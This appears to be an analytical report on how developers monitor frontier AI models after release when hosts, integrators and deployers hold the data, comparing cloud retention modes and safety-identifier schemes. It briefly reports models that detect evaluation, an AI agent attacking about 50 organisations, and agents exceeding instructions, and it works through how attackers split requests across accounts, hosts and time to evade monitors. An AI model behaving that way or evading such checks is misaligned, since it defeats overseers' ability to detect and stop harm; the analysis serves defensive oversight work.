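# Monitoring frontier AI models after release when other companies or agencies stand between the developer and the users

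## Who stands between a developer and its users, and what each of them can see

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of an AI system after people have started to use it. It includes logging errors, reading complaints, counting attempts at fraud, and tracing an accident back to the output that led to it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why testing before release does not replace this work. Those tests run in controlled settings that leave out most of what happens in real use. A model may also answer the same request differently on two occasions, and some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it appears.

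A small number of companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. These developers want monitoring data because they can retrain, restrict or withdraw their models, but much of the data arises elsewhere. Other firms may run a model on their own computers, build it into products and sell those products to organisations whose staff never deal with the developer. The developer then learns of harm or misuse only if the parties in between collect the information and pass it on.

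### The parties

A language model can answer a user's request without any part of the exchange reaching a computer that belongs to the company that trained it. For example, a hospital might book its appointments with a product that a software firm built around a language model. The firm buys access to the model from a cloud company, which runs it in its own data centre under an agreement with the company that trained it. When a booking clerk asks the product to rearrange Thursday's clinic, the request goes to the software firm's system and then to the cloud company's machines, and the answer returns the same way.

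That company is the developer, which also decides how to release the model. The cloud company is the host, the software firm is the integrator, the hospital is the deployer, and the clerk is the end user, though an automated agent acting for the clerk could also be the end user. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, call the integrator an application developer. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, add the people whom the system affects, a group that no contract in the chain mentions. In the hospital these are the patients, who never use the product themselves but suffer if it goes wrong.

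One company can hold several roles. Stein and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and supplies the application, although it may rent the servers from a cloud provider. In their other examples, different companies hold the roles. Microsoft hosts the French developer Mistral's model Mistral Large on its Azure cloud, and the language-teaching company Duolingo built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each commercial relationship brings an expectation of confidentiality. A customer that pays a vendor to process its data expects the vendor not to read the data or send it to a third company.

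If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement, whether that is a cloud company, an integrator on rented servers, or a private person at home. A cloud company that runs such a model still receives and processes usage data. Stein and colleagues think it would be difficult to collect this data at scale where the hosts are many and small. Rao and colleagues quote a participant in a NIST workshop who called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract."

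### Three kinds of information, and what they are for

Stein and Dunlop divided post-deployment information into three categories in June 2024, and developed these categories in a paper with Bernardi later that year. Model integration and usage information covers who uses the model, which products contain it, in which sectors and countries, and how heavily it is used. Application usage information covers what people do with those products, and comes from logs, user feedback and field tests. Impact and incident information covers what happens as a result, from single accidents and near misses to slow effects on employment or public trust.

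The paper argues that governments should gather all this and lists data they might request. Hosts would usually supply the total volume of use and its breakdown by sector and region. Application developers would usually supply the purpose of a request (such as CV screening or therapy), the use of tools such as a web browser, and anonymised chat logs. Stein and colleagues name no usual supplier for data on incidents and impacts, and write that observation is generally the better source for these.

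A developer needs the same information for narrower purposes, such as correcting the model. An engineer can learn very little from a complaint that the scheduling product lost a patient's appointment. To reproduce the fault, the engineer needs the clerk's request, any instructions the integrator's software added, the model version and the output. Stein and colleagues call monitoring "interconnected" when it links a complaint to such details, and suggest joining incident reports to logs of a model's reasoning so that the developer can choose a suitable safeguard. The developer can then use integration information to find out which other products contain the same version and whom to warn.

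To stop an abuser, the developer or someone acting for it needs a different combination: content that reveals the purpose of the requests and an account it can suspend. If it has only the content, it can block that type of request, but the same person can rephrase and try again. Knowing only who the user is gives it no grounds to act. Volume and timing help to find suspects, since a burst of near-identical requests at night doesn't look like a clerk at work, but they rarely show what the requests were for. Speed matters more than completeness here, and the developer need not wait for harm to occur.

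A legal duty to report, such as the one the EU's AI Act imposes for serious incidents, depends mainly on the outcome and on when the company learned of it. A developer could have every prompt and output and still not know that a reportable incident had occurred.

The other parties have reasons, some of them good, to withhold information from the developer. Users put personal matters into prompts. Figures on use by sector can reveal gaps in the market to a competitor, which is a particular concern for an integrator if the developer sells a rival product. Stein and colleagues also see a perverse incentive in misuse statistics, such as counts of refused requests and closed accounts, because a company that must report what it detects may prefer to detect less. Details of misuse can also help future attackers. Information can still go up the chain, but these concerns are a reason to send the developer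 only what a given purpose requires.

### Who holds what by default

The table shows five routes by which a model reaches its users, and who ordinarily holds four kinds of data on each route. "Content" means the prompts and outputs. "By default" means unless a contract term moves the data elsewhere. On the cloud-hosted route, a deployer buys the model directly from a cloud company; the integrator's route adds a software firm between them.

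| Route | Content | Account identity | Volume and timing | Real-world outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer | End user, or the deployer that employs the end user |
| Cloud-hosted model | Host while it processes a request; deployer in its own logs | Host knows the deployer; deployer knows its staff | Host | Deployer |
| Integrator's product | Integrator; also whichever company runs the model, while it processes a request | Integrator or deployer knows the person; host knows the integrator | Integrator for each customer; host for the integrator's total | Deployer |
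| Air-gapped network | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Classified system | The government agency, and contractors with clearance | The agency | The agency, and contractors with clearance | The agency |

The top three rows are based on Stein and colleagues' account of what hosts and application developers receive. The bottom two follow from how such systems work. An air-gapped network has no outside connection, so data stays with whoever runs the network until somebody carries it out, and on a classified system secrecy rules restrict who may do that. Arrangements vary in practice, because the cloud's retention terms determine how long a host keeps content and whether the developer may look at it. An integrator may also run the model on its own servers, which makes it the host as well.

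The right-hand column contains neither a host nor a developer. On the commercial routes, the companies whose machines process the content seldom learn what happened next. Suppose the hospital's product, asked to shorten a waiting list, drops every patient whose referral letter uses an unfamiliar abbreviation. The output is an ordinary list of names, so a safety classifier, the automated system that checks content for signs of misuse or dangerous behaviour, would find nothing to flag. Six weeks later, a patient who should have had a scan arrives in the emergency department. The hospital now knows the outcome, but its staff may put it down to a clerical error because they saw only a calendar. They did not see the prompt that the integrator's software wrote, and they may not know which model produced the answer, or that a model was involved.

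Even if the hospital suspects the software, its report has to go through the software firm and then the cloud company to reach the developer. If the hospital, the firm and the cloud company each passed on half of the cases they learned about, one in eight would reach the developer. Some of those would arrive without the prompt, because the hospital never had it and the cloud company no longer has it.

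On air-gapped and classified systems, a single organisation may hold both the content and the outcome, so it could in principle connect them better than anyone on the commercial routes can. The developer has access to neither by default.

A host or developer can detect some harms from the content itself, without outside reports. Sexual imagery of children is the clearest example. The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups, reviewed what 13 model providers had made public. The providers do report such imagery when users upload or generate it, but it remains unknown how common other misuse of their models is. This difference may also have legal causes, but it fits the pattern in the table, because a fraudster's email looks much like any other email until someone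 loses money.

### Evidence of the gap

NIST's study, by Rao and colleagues, is the broadest inquiry into these problems so far. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers, and the team sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme. The study lists an "immature information sharing ecosystem" among the gaps that affect every kind of monitoring. Participants asked what sharing should look like "up and down the value chain", and when a party should report in each direction. They were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. They also saw little incentive to report incidents, and said that which incidents come to light depends heavily on news coverage.

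Several of the complaints came from the lower end of the chain. One participant could not see what the suppliers of third-party applications would do with the organisation's data, or tell whether those applications were trustworthy. Others described employers who cannot tell which AI services their staff use, because some staff use personal accounts even where the employer provides an authorised tool. Such an employer cannot give the developer a complete account of use, even if it wants to. Logging is also difficult when a system's components run on separate infrastructure, because each component keeps its own records and someone has to combine them to see what happened. A participant also asked how to monitor systems on air-gapped networks, and the study records no answer.

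This evidence is testimony from workshop participants, and the study does not measure how many incident reports fail to reach a developer. The sessions were not recorded, so the quotations come from notes. At the largest workshop, which had 157 participants, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and only about 24 as working for compute providers or model hosts, the companies that process most of the content (people could choose more than one role). Still, participants from different places in the chain described the same problem, and the literature up to mid-2025 supports their accounts.

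In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other American universities score companies on what they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covered 13 developers. On average, they satisfied 69% of the indicators on acceptable-use policies, 43% of those on post-deployment monitoring (which include whether a company discloses incidents of misuse), 29% of those on impact and 25% of those on usage data. All 13 companies publish what they permit and forbid, but none gives detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model.

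IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to other businesses, told the researchers that they lack information from deployers about how intensively customers use their models and for what. This is better evidence that developers lack usage data than low disclosure is, since low disclosure could simply mean that a developer has the data and won't publish it. The two companies also scored highest on usage data, at 80% and 100%, perhaps partly because since 2025 a developer can earn a point by stating that it does not have a piece of information and naming the party that does. A company can therefore score well by admitting what it doesn't know, while one that has full logs but doesn't want to publish them gets no points. Some indicators cover only the distribution channels for which the developer has usage data, which implies that there are others. The 2024 edition, as quoted by Rao and colleagues,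 says that developers do not know how their model is used unless a deployer monitors its use, or receives such information from its customers, and shares it.

The index's average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports the decline alongside a rise in documented AI incidents. The two years' scores should be compared with care, because Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter. The index also provides little information about what hosts know or pass on, because Microsoft, one of the largest hosts of other companies' models, declined to take part, and Amazon and Google appear as developers of their own models.

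A developer can see more when it also hosts the model. Partnership on AI found that providers which host their own services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy. Anthropic, for example, has published an analysis of a million consumer conversations. But the same review found that the public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are, even though several of the 13 providers run very large services of their own and hold the content that passes through them.

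*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, an earlier study by Pratt and Tanjaya for Partnership on AI, attributes part of the problem to a lack of agreed responsibilities, which lets each organisation treat the work as another's job. Model providers may lack data from deployment, while application developers generate that data but may be unable to share it for privacy or competitive reasons. The study suggests that the companies which deploy applications may be well placed to collect usage information, and model providers to aggregate it. That seems right for usage, but collecting information about harm has to start with the deployer, which in the hospital's case means the people who see the patients.

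Even willing parties could not share everything a developer wants, because some of it does not exist yet. Stein and Dunlop distinguish information that a company already has from information that takes extra work to produce, and they judge that most companies have the first but lack the second. For example, the integrator already has a log of prompts, but somebody must compare it with the hospital's patient records to find that the model caused missed appointments. A contract can require the integrator to hand over its log, but it will not yield that finding unless it also specifies who makes the comparison and who pays for it.

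## Monitoring a model that runs in another company's cloud

A developer that lets a cloud company run its model has to agree with that company on who stores the content, who runs the safety classifiers, who reads what the classifiers flag, and who hears about it afterwards. These arrangements can differ between two models in the same data centre. For Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's cloud, they changed three times between June and November 2026, and the two companies' public documentation shows how each change affected what Anthropic could see.

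### Amazon Bedrock's older default

Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets customers use models from many developers. AWS's documentation page *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described the older arrangement as it stood in April 2026. AWS ran classifiers over prompts and outputs to assign a type of harm and a level of confidence, then looked for recurring behaviour in those scores. AWS did not store the prompts or outputs, and nobody read them. If the scores suggested a violation, AWS could email the customer to ask about it and suspend the customer if it did not reply.

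The developer had no access to content either. The most it could expect was for AWS to use its reserved right to "compile and share anonymized classifier metrics" with it. Suppose the metrics for one month showed 400 high-confidence hits for cyberattacks. The developer would know that attackers were trying its model, but it could not reproduce any of the requests or tell how they were worded, whether they came from one customer or 400, or whether the model had complied.

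According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Bedrock got through companies' procurement and legal reviews because of the promise that data would stay inside AWS.

### What changed in 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, but Fable, the version for general release, has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains the new policy that applies to both. A Covered Model is one whose abilities go well beyond those of earlier Claude models and create a higher risk if misused. By default, its prompts and outputs are kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offers it. By late November the list had grown to six models, all versions of Fable or Mythos.

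The policy conflicted with zero data retention, a commitment to store no prompts or outputs once the model has answered a request. Many business customers had such an agreement, but there are exceptions. Anthropic stores no prompts or outputs "except where needed to comply with law or combat misuse or harm", and it always keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI has a similar exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them.

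On Bedrock, the new policy took the form of a setting called `provider_data_share`. In June, AWS's *Data retention* listed it as the only setting under which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would run. Customers who selected it agreed to let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for up to 30 days. Three days after the models became available, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw them, citing a US export control directive unrelated to data retention. Fable 5 has since returned to general availability.

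Customers objected to the data sharing, and on 1 September Anthropic announced a different arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can hold the stored content themselves under this arrangement. Bedrock then introduced a setting called `aws_review`, under which Amazon keeps the content, its staff may read it, and the developer receives none of it. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta on 23 November, and Bonifacic (2026) reported the change that day in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

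### How Bedrock's retention modes work

The autumn version of AWS's *Data retention* ranks Bedrock's four retention modes from least to most permissive as `none`, `default`, `aws_review` and `provider_data_share`. Under `none`, AWS writes no content to durable storage. Under `default`, the model's own policy applies, and AWS may keep content for safety purposes. Under `aws_review`, AWS may keep content and have its staff read it. AWS now calls `provider_data_share` a legacy mode and shares nothing with developers under it.

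A customer can choose a mode, or the value `inherit`, for a single project or for its whole account in one region. Bedrock checks the project, then the account, then the model's default, and the first value other than `inherit` becomes the effective mode. Each model also has a list of accepted modes, which amounts to a minimum. Bedrock serves the request if the effective mode meets that minimum. Otherwise the model is unavailable. The table applies this rule to Fable 5 and to Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model outside the Covered Models policy.

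| Customer's effective mode | Claude Opus 4.8 (minimum `none`) | Claude Fable 5 (minimum `aws_review`) |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | Available; AWS stores nothing | Unavailable |
| `default` | Available; AWS stores nothing | Unavailable |
| `aws_review` | Available; AWS stores nothing | Available; AWS keeps content for up to 30 days and may review it |
| `provider_data_share` | Available; AWS stores nothing | Available, on the same terms as `aws_review` |

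The customer's mode therefore only sets what AWS may do with the content, and the model's requirement determines what AWS does. Suppose a hospital sets its account to `none` and one research project to `aws_review`. The researchers can use Fable 5, and AWS keeps their requests to it. Anyone else at the hospital who tries Fable 5 gets an error. Both groups can use Opus 4.8, and AWS keeps nothing from either.

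Querying a model's current list of accepted modes is safer than relying on examples in the documentation, because the examples can change. In June, AWS gave Opus 4.8 as an example of a model with a minimum of `default`, whose content AWS would retain. The autumn version of the documentation lists the model's minimum as `none`.

These minimums give the developer some control even when it receives no data. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to Fable 5 and decides which customers are exempt. For an exempt customer, AWS adds `none` to the model's list, which removes the requirement.

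How much traffic AWS stores also depends on the developer. According to the November version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, runs automated checks over it, and may have its staff read whatever a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, it stores only the flagged traffic. This is less intrusive, but AWS can't later re-examine requests that weren't flagged when they arrived. The November version no longer mentions anonymised metrics for developers. AWS may still supply them, but developers can't count on that from the public documentation.

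### Does detection require stored content?

Anthropic justifies the policy in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* on the grounds that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of many small tasks that look ordinary on their own. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent attacked about 50 organisations, passing tasks to other agents and keeping stolen credentials from one session to the next.

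An attacker can avoid detection by spreading requests across accounts. For example, if a monitor raises an alarm at ten suspicious requests per account, an attacker who sends five from each of 12 accounts won't trigger it. A monitor that combined the 12 accounts would count 60 suspicious requests, six times the threshold.

The length of the record also matters. If the 60 requests arrive at two a day, a monitor that links the accounts but keeps only one day of records counts two of them. With a 30-day record, it counts ten by the fifth day. A patient attacker could still evade it by sending one request every four days, because no 30-day period would then contain more than eight. The campaign would then take eight months, which might be too slow to be useful to the attacker.

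Linking the accounts is the harder problem. Adding up suspicious requests across all accounts would produce too many false alarms. If a classifier wrongly marks one harmless request in 1,000, a host that handles a million requests a day will collect about 1,000 false marks daily, and an alarm triggered by every ten marks would go off about every 15 minutes. The monitor therefore needs evidence that these 12 accounts are connected, such as a shared payment card or network address, or nearly identical wording. Account records can supply the card and the address, but finding similar wording requires the content or something derived from it.

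The example therefore supports keeping some record across accounts, but it doesn't prove that the record must contain prompts. The classifier had marked all 60 requests as suspicious when they arrived. A list of those marks, with the account, date and type of harm, would be enough to count the requests. Anthropic keeps classifier results even for customers with zero data retention.

Stored content is more useful when the classifier flags nothing at first. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. Stored content also lets a developer search last month's traffic for a jailbreak it discovered today. A reviewer who can read the exchange has a better chance of telling a criminal from a security team testing its own company's systems.

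Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argued in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time. How much it has to retain is an empirical question, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives figures in its announcements for how many cases were found through stored content that stored scores would have missed. Anthropic's argument is plausible and its threat report shows that such campaigns exist, but outsiders can't yet judge whether keeping everybody's prompts for 30 days is proportionate.

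### The objections, and how far the replies meet them

Confidentiality was the main objection in June. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that Bedrock's entire value lay in being a neutral party between customers and model providers, and that if Anthropic could read the content, customers might as well buy from Anthropic directly. Farris also pointed out that AWS warned that content would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic wrote on its support page that the data would stay in AWS. Farris suggested that both could be true if the data stayed in Amazon's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there.

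Anthropic replied that it wanted the content for safety work and that it does not train on business customers' data without explicit permission. By default, its staff can't read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in controlled circumstances, such as when an automated system flags something, and a log they can't alter records each access. These limits reduce the risk of abuse by Anthropic, but Anthropic is still an additional company with access to the data. A bank that has promised its clients to list every such company would have to add Anthropic to the list, amend its contracts and reconsider its legal basis for sending the data.

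Microsoft, which sells Anthropic's models on its own cloud, was among the customers that hesitated. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the data retention terms, and that Anthropic could keep some content for up to two years. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* explains that the two-year maximum applies to content that Anthropic's safety systems flag.

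US health privacy law requires a hospital to have a business associate agreement, a contract that sets out how patient data will be protected, with any supplier that handles the data. Some Bedrock customers had such an agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic, and InfoQ quotes one of them asking whether Anthropic would offer an agreement through Bedrock. The move to `aws_review` should ease this problem because the content stays with AWS. A hospital would still need to check that its agreement with AWS covers 30 days of storage and possible reading by Amazon's staff, neither of which was part of the older default.

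European customers worried about the CLOUD Act, a US law under which American authorities can demand data from American companies even if the data is abroad. Farris raised this as a concern about Anthropic, and a German user quoted by InfoQ called the new terms a deal breaker. But Amazon is American too, so having it hold the content instead of Anthropic does little to answer the objection. Whether the content is stored at all matters more, because a company that deletes a prompt after answering it can't hand it over later. `aws_review` therefore leaves the European objection largely in place. Customers who allow Bedrock to process requests in other regions face a further complication, because AWS then stores the content in the region that processed it.

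The complaint about lack of notice was directed more at AWS than at Anthropic. The data-sharing setting went live with the models, and security teams had no warning. Anyone with the right access key could change the setting for a whole account, and the change appeared in a different event log from the one many companies' monitoring tools watched. AWS provided a way to block data sharing across an organisation, but Farris found that AWS published the documentation only after the launch, without announcing it.

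In AWS's defence, a customer's content went to Anthropic only if someone there turned on sharing, and earlier models kept their existing terms. But that person might be an engineer eager to try a new model rather than the person responsible for the company's data. AWS later published guidance on confining Fable 5 to separate projects.

### Two designs that leave content with the customer

Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in response to these objections, working with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Many of the customers accepted the case for monitoring, but regulated firms in particular found it hard to let a supplier keep their data.

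Under the scheme, a customer sets up storage in its own cloud account and can protect it with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Users' prompts and the model's outputs go into this storage, and neither Anthropic nor the cloud company retains a copy after the transfer. Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of traffic, with new exchanges replacing old ones. They look for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone is using stolen credentials. They can also detect an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by breaking into a database.

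If the systems find a worrying pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects it and investigates using its own logs, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Anthropic runs the detection on its own platform. Pogorelec reports that on Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs it and the data never leaves that company's environment.

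Eligible customers may use Fable with zero data retention until they can move to the new scheme. AWS will end this exemption on Bedrock on 31 December 2026. In the meantime, real-time classifiers still check each request, but no content is stored, so it can't be searched for the wider patterns that Anthropic gave as its reason for retention. Anthropic limits the risk by choosing which organisations qualify and generally restricting them to internal business applications. It evidently considers a temporary gap in monitoring acceptable for customers it knows.

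OpenAI's design, Private Safety Processing, differs mainly in what the developer learns. OpenAI previewed it on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. An automated system examines related interactions together. When it identifies a risk, the customer receives the full alert and can investigate in its own records, while OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity. OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can appeal and can choose to send OpenAI some of the content in support.

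OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but neither seems to have happened by early December 2026. The paper matters because customers currently have to take OpenAI's word that its staff can't see the content. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, discusses possible technical guarantees in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. They include confidential computing, which processes data in protected hardware that the machine's operator can't inspect, and remote attestation, which lets a machine prove to an outsider what software it is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. An update, for instance, changes the software whose behaviour the customer has just verified.

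The next table compares the arrangements. "Developer" means Anthropic in every row except the last, where it means OpenAI.

| Arrangement | Stores content | Runs classifiers | Reads flagged content | Hears of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock's older default | Nobody | AWS | Nobody | AWS, which may question the customer; developer receives anonymised metrics at most |
| Bedrock with `provider_data_share`, June 2026 | Developer, for up to 30 days | Developer | Developer's approved reviewers | Developer |
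| Bedrock with `aws_review` | AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS | AWS staff | AWS, which may question the customer |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's platform | Customer | Developer | Customer's staff | Customer |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Bedrock or Google | Customer | Cloud company | Customer's staff | Customer |
| Private Safety Processing | Customer, or developer under the customer's keys | Developer's automated systems | Customer's staff | Customer in full; developer sees category and severity |

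### Google's and Microsoft's clouds

Google's arrangement resembles Bedrock's. Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for other companies' models, but keeps prompts and responses for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 30 days. Its terms for such models include an Advanced AI Safety Addendum, which a customer's administrators can prevent staff from accepting. IntuitionLabs quotes Google as warning that customers may be unable to opt out of logging for some advanced features.

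It is less clear whether any of this content reaches Anthropic. In June, Google Cloud's documentation said the platform could share logs for specific advanced models with certain partners. According to Anthropic's current support page, the retained data stays in Google's cloud. The two statements are compatible if Google can share logs but does not do so for Claude, or if Anthropic reads them within Google's cloud. A customer that needs to know should ask for a written answer.

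Microsoft's position was different, according to the last clear public account, from April 2026. Customers could find Claude in Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for AI models, and pay for it through Microsoft, but they agreed to Anthropic's terms. Anthropic, not Microsoft, was the legal processor of the data, meaning the party that handles it on the customer's behalf. Anthropic can therefore see much more on Foundry than on Bedrock, even though both look like cloud services to the buyer. Anthropic's default retention policy applies on Foundry, and a customer with zero data retention has to open a separate Azure subscription to use Fable. Foundry did not yet support Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in late November.

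The same distinction exists within Amazon's cloud. AWS also offers Claude Platform on AWS, for which Anthropic handles retained data just as it does for direct customers. Knowing that a deployer "uses Claude on AWS" is therefore not enough to determine what the developer can see.

### What the developer loses

The customer is often the right party to review a flag. If a thief uses a bank's stolen credentials to plan an attack, the bank has a strong reason to investigate. It can also quickly find out whether the activity came from its own security testers, which Anthropic could not do from the text alone. The bank's staff may be the only people with permission to read the material.

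Even in this favourable case, the developer may not learn how the thief got past the model's safeguards. The bank can change its passwords and take no further action, while the same technique still works against every other customer. The developer also loses a way to check its classifiers. If no one tells it which flags were real, it can't calculate how many were false alarms or find the attacks that the classifiers missed. According to Pogorelec, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also prohibits Anthropic from using the content to train its classifiers.

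The arrangement is weakest when the customer is the abuser. A company that opened its account to prepare cyberattacks would receive the Safety Case about its own activity. The Case contains no prompts, but the company has them in its own storage and could probably work out which ones were flagged. It could then change its methods or move to another account.

Anthropic still has some protection against such a customer. Its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic, it chooses who is eligible, and it can withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. But real-time classifiers judge requests one at a time, and the attacker with 12 accounts had spread its requests to defeat that kind of check. According to Anthropic's announcement, flags go directly to the customer, and there is no mention of a copy for Anthropic. On its own platform, Anthropic runs the detection and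 could keep a record of each flag without reading any content. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, it does not run the detection, so it would depend on the cloud company to report flags.

OpenAI's design is better in this respect, because the developer receives a signal that the customer can't suppress afterwards. The signal may still be hard to act on, since "Offensive cyber activity, high severity" could describe a criminal or a licensed security tester. OpenAI has to rely on the customer to send the content that would show which it is. An honest customer will usually want to clear its name, but a dishonest one can refuse or send only harmless content. OpenAI must then either suspend accounts based only on a category and a severity score, accepting that some of them are innocent, or leave some abusers in place.

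A customer that controls the storage and the keys might also delete incriminating exchanges before the automated system reaches them, or revoke the system's access altogether. Neither company explains in its announcement what would happen then. One remedy would be to stop serving the model whenever the monitoring system loses access, much as Bedrock already refuses requests when a customer's retention mode is too low.

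Review by the host avoids the worst of these problems. Under `aws_review`, AWS is independent of the customer, can read the flagged content, and can suspend the account. Its interests differ somewhat from the developer's, since it earns money from the customer's use and the model is not its own to repair. AWS's documentation does not describe any reporting of the reviewers' findings to Anthropic, though a private contract may require it. Without such reporting, an abuser that AWS suspends can open an account on Google's cloud, and Google would not know about the earlier abuse.

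Each host also sees only its own share of a campaign. Suppose the attacker now divides its 12 accounts equally among Bedrock, Google's cloud and Anthropic's own platform, and sends two suspicious requests from each account. Even if each host links the four accounts on its own system, it counts only eight requests, which is below the threshold of ten. Only someone with records from all three hosts would count 24. The developer is the natural party to combine these records, and it could do so without seeing the prompts if the hosts sent it the time and type of each flag with a reliable identifier for the account.

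Such an identifier is of limited use when the customer is an integrator. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude offer zero data retention to their own eligible business customers, and is working to bring such products into Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A flag on one of these products may correctly identify the integrator's account without showing the developer who sent the request.

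## Tracing misuse to a person behind an integrator's account

An integrator's software usually sends all its users' requests through one account with one API key, a secret string that programs use like a password. The developer, or the host if there is one, therefore sees a single customer sending many requests.

Suppose an integrator has 50,000 users who each send about 20 requests a day, and one of them is preparing cyberattacks. The account sends about a million requests a day, and at the error rate assumed earlier, the classifier falsely marks about 1,000 of them. That number will often vary by 30 or more by chance. The abuser's 60 suspicious requests raise the total to about 1,060, which could also occur on a slightly unusual day without any abuse. Even if the developer notices the increase, it must either suspend the account, which cuts off 49,999 innocent users, or leave it open and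 refuse the suspicious requests one by one.

Now suppose the integrator gives each user a fixed code and attaches it to all of that user's requests. An honest user collects a false mark about once every 50 days, while the abuser collects 60 marks in one day. The developer can easily find the abuser and block only that code. In practice, false marks are less evenly spread, because a toxicologist or a security tester may trigger the classifier every working day. A high count is therefore a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove misuse.

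### The identifiers an integrator can send

OpenAI calls its version of this code a `safety_identifier`. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises integrators to hash the user's name or email address, which turns it into a meaningless string, and to send a session identifier for visitors who have not logged in. Integrators must send the code separately to each OpenAI interface. If an integrator labels its text requests but not its image requests, OpenAI can't attribute the images to a particular user.

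Anthropic accepts a similar code, called `user_id`. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* says that sending the code is optional for integrators, but that it lets Anthropic locate violations more precisely. Anthropic is also testing a fuller record. According to its *Create User Profile*, an integrator can register a profile for each customer, with details such as country, account status and sign-up date, and then refer to that profile in each request.

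Integrators that use OpenAI's models on Azure can add an end user's identifier and network address to their requests. Microsoft includes these in alerts from its security service, Defender for Cloud, to help the integrator's own security analysts investigate. A network address can connect several accounts that one person opened, but everyone in an office may share one address, and an abuser can change theirs by using a VPN.

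| Identifier | What it contains | Required? | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's `safety_identifier` | Hashed name or email address, or a session identifier | No, but recommended | OpenAI, which can block that user |
| Anthropic's `user_id` | Hashed user identifier | No | Anthropic, to locate a violation; the integrator, to act against the user |
| Anthropic's user profile (in beta) | Country, account status, sign-up date, hashed name and email address | Every field is optional | Anthropic |
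| Microsoft's `EndUserId` and `SourceIP` | User identifier and network address | No | The customer's security analysts |

OpenAI publishes the most detail about what happens after a flag, and its rules depend on the type of danger. Its *Safety checks* covers biology and chemistry. OpenAI may first withhold the model's answer to a suspected user while it runs further checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's identifier from its models, and it currently has no way to unblock one. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI emails a warning, then cuts off the whole organisation's access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days.

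OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which applies to its specialised models GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, provides for temporary restrictions. An integrator that sends no user identifiers may lose access for its entire organisation when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If it does send them, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The restriction lasts seven days unless support staff lift it earlier. Sending identifiers is optional here too, but an integrator with 50,000 users has a strong commercial reason to do so.

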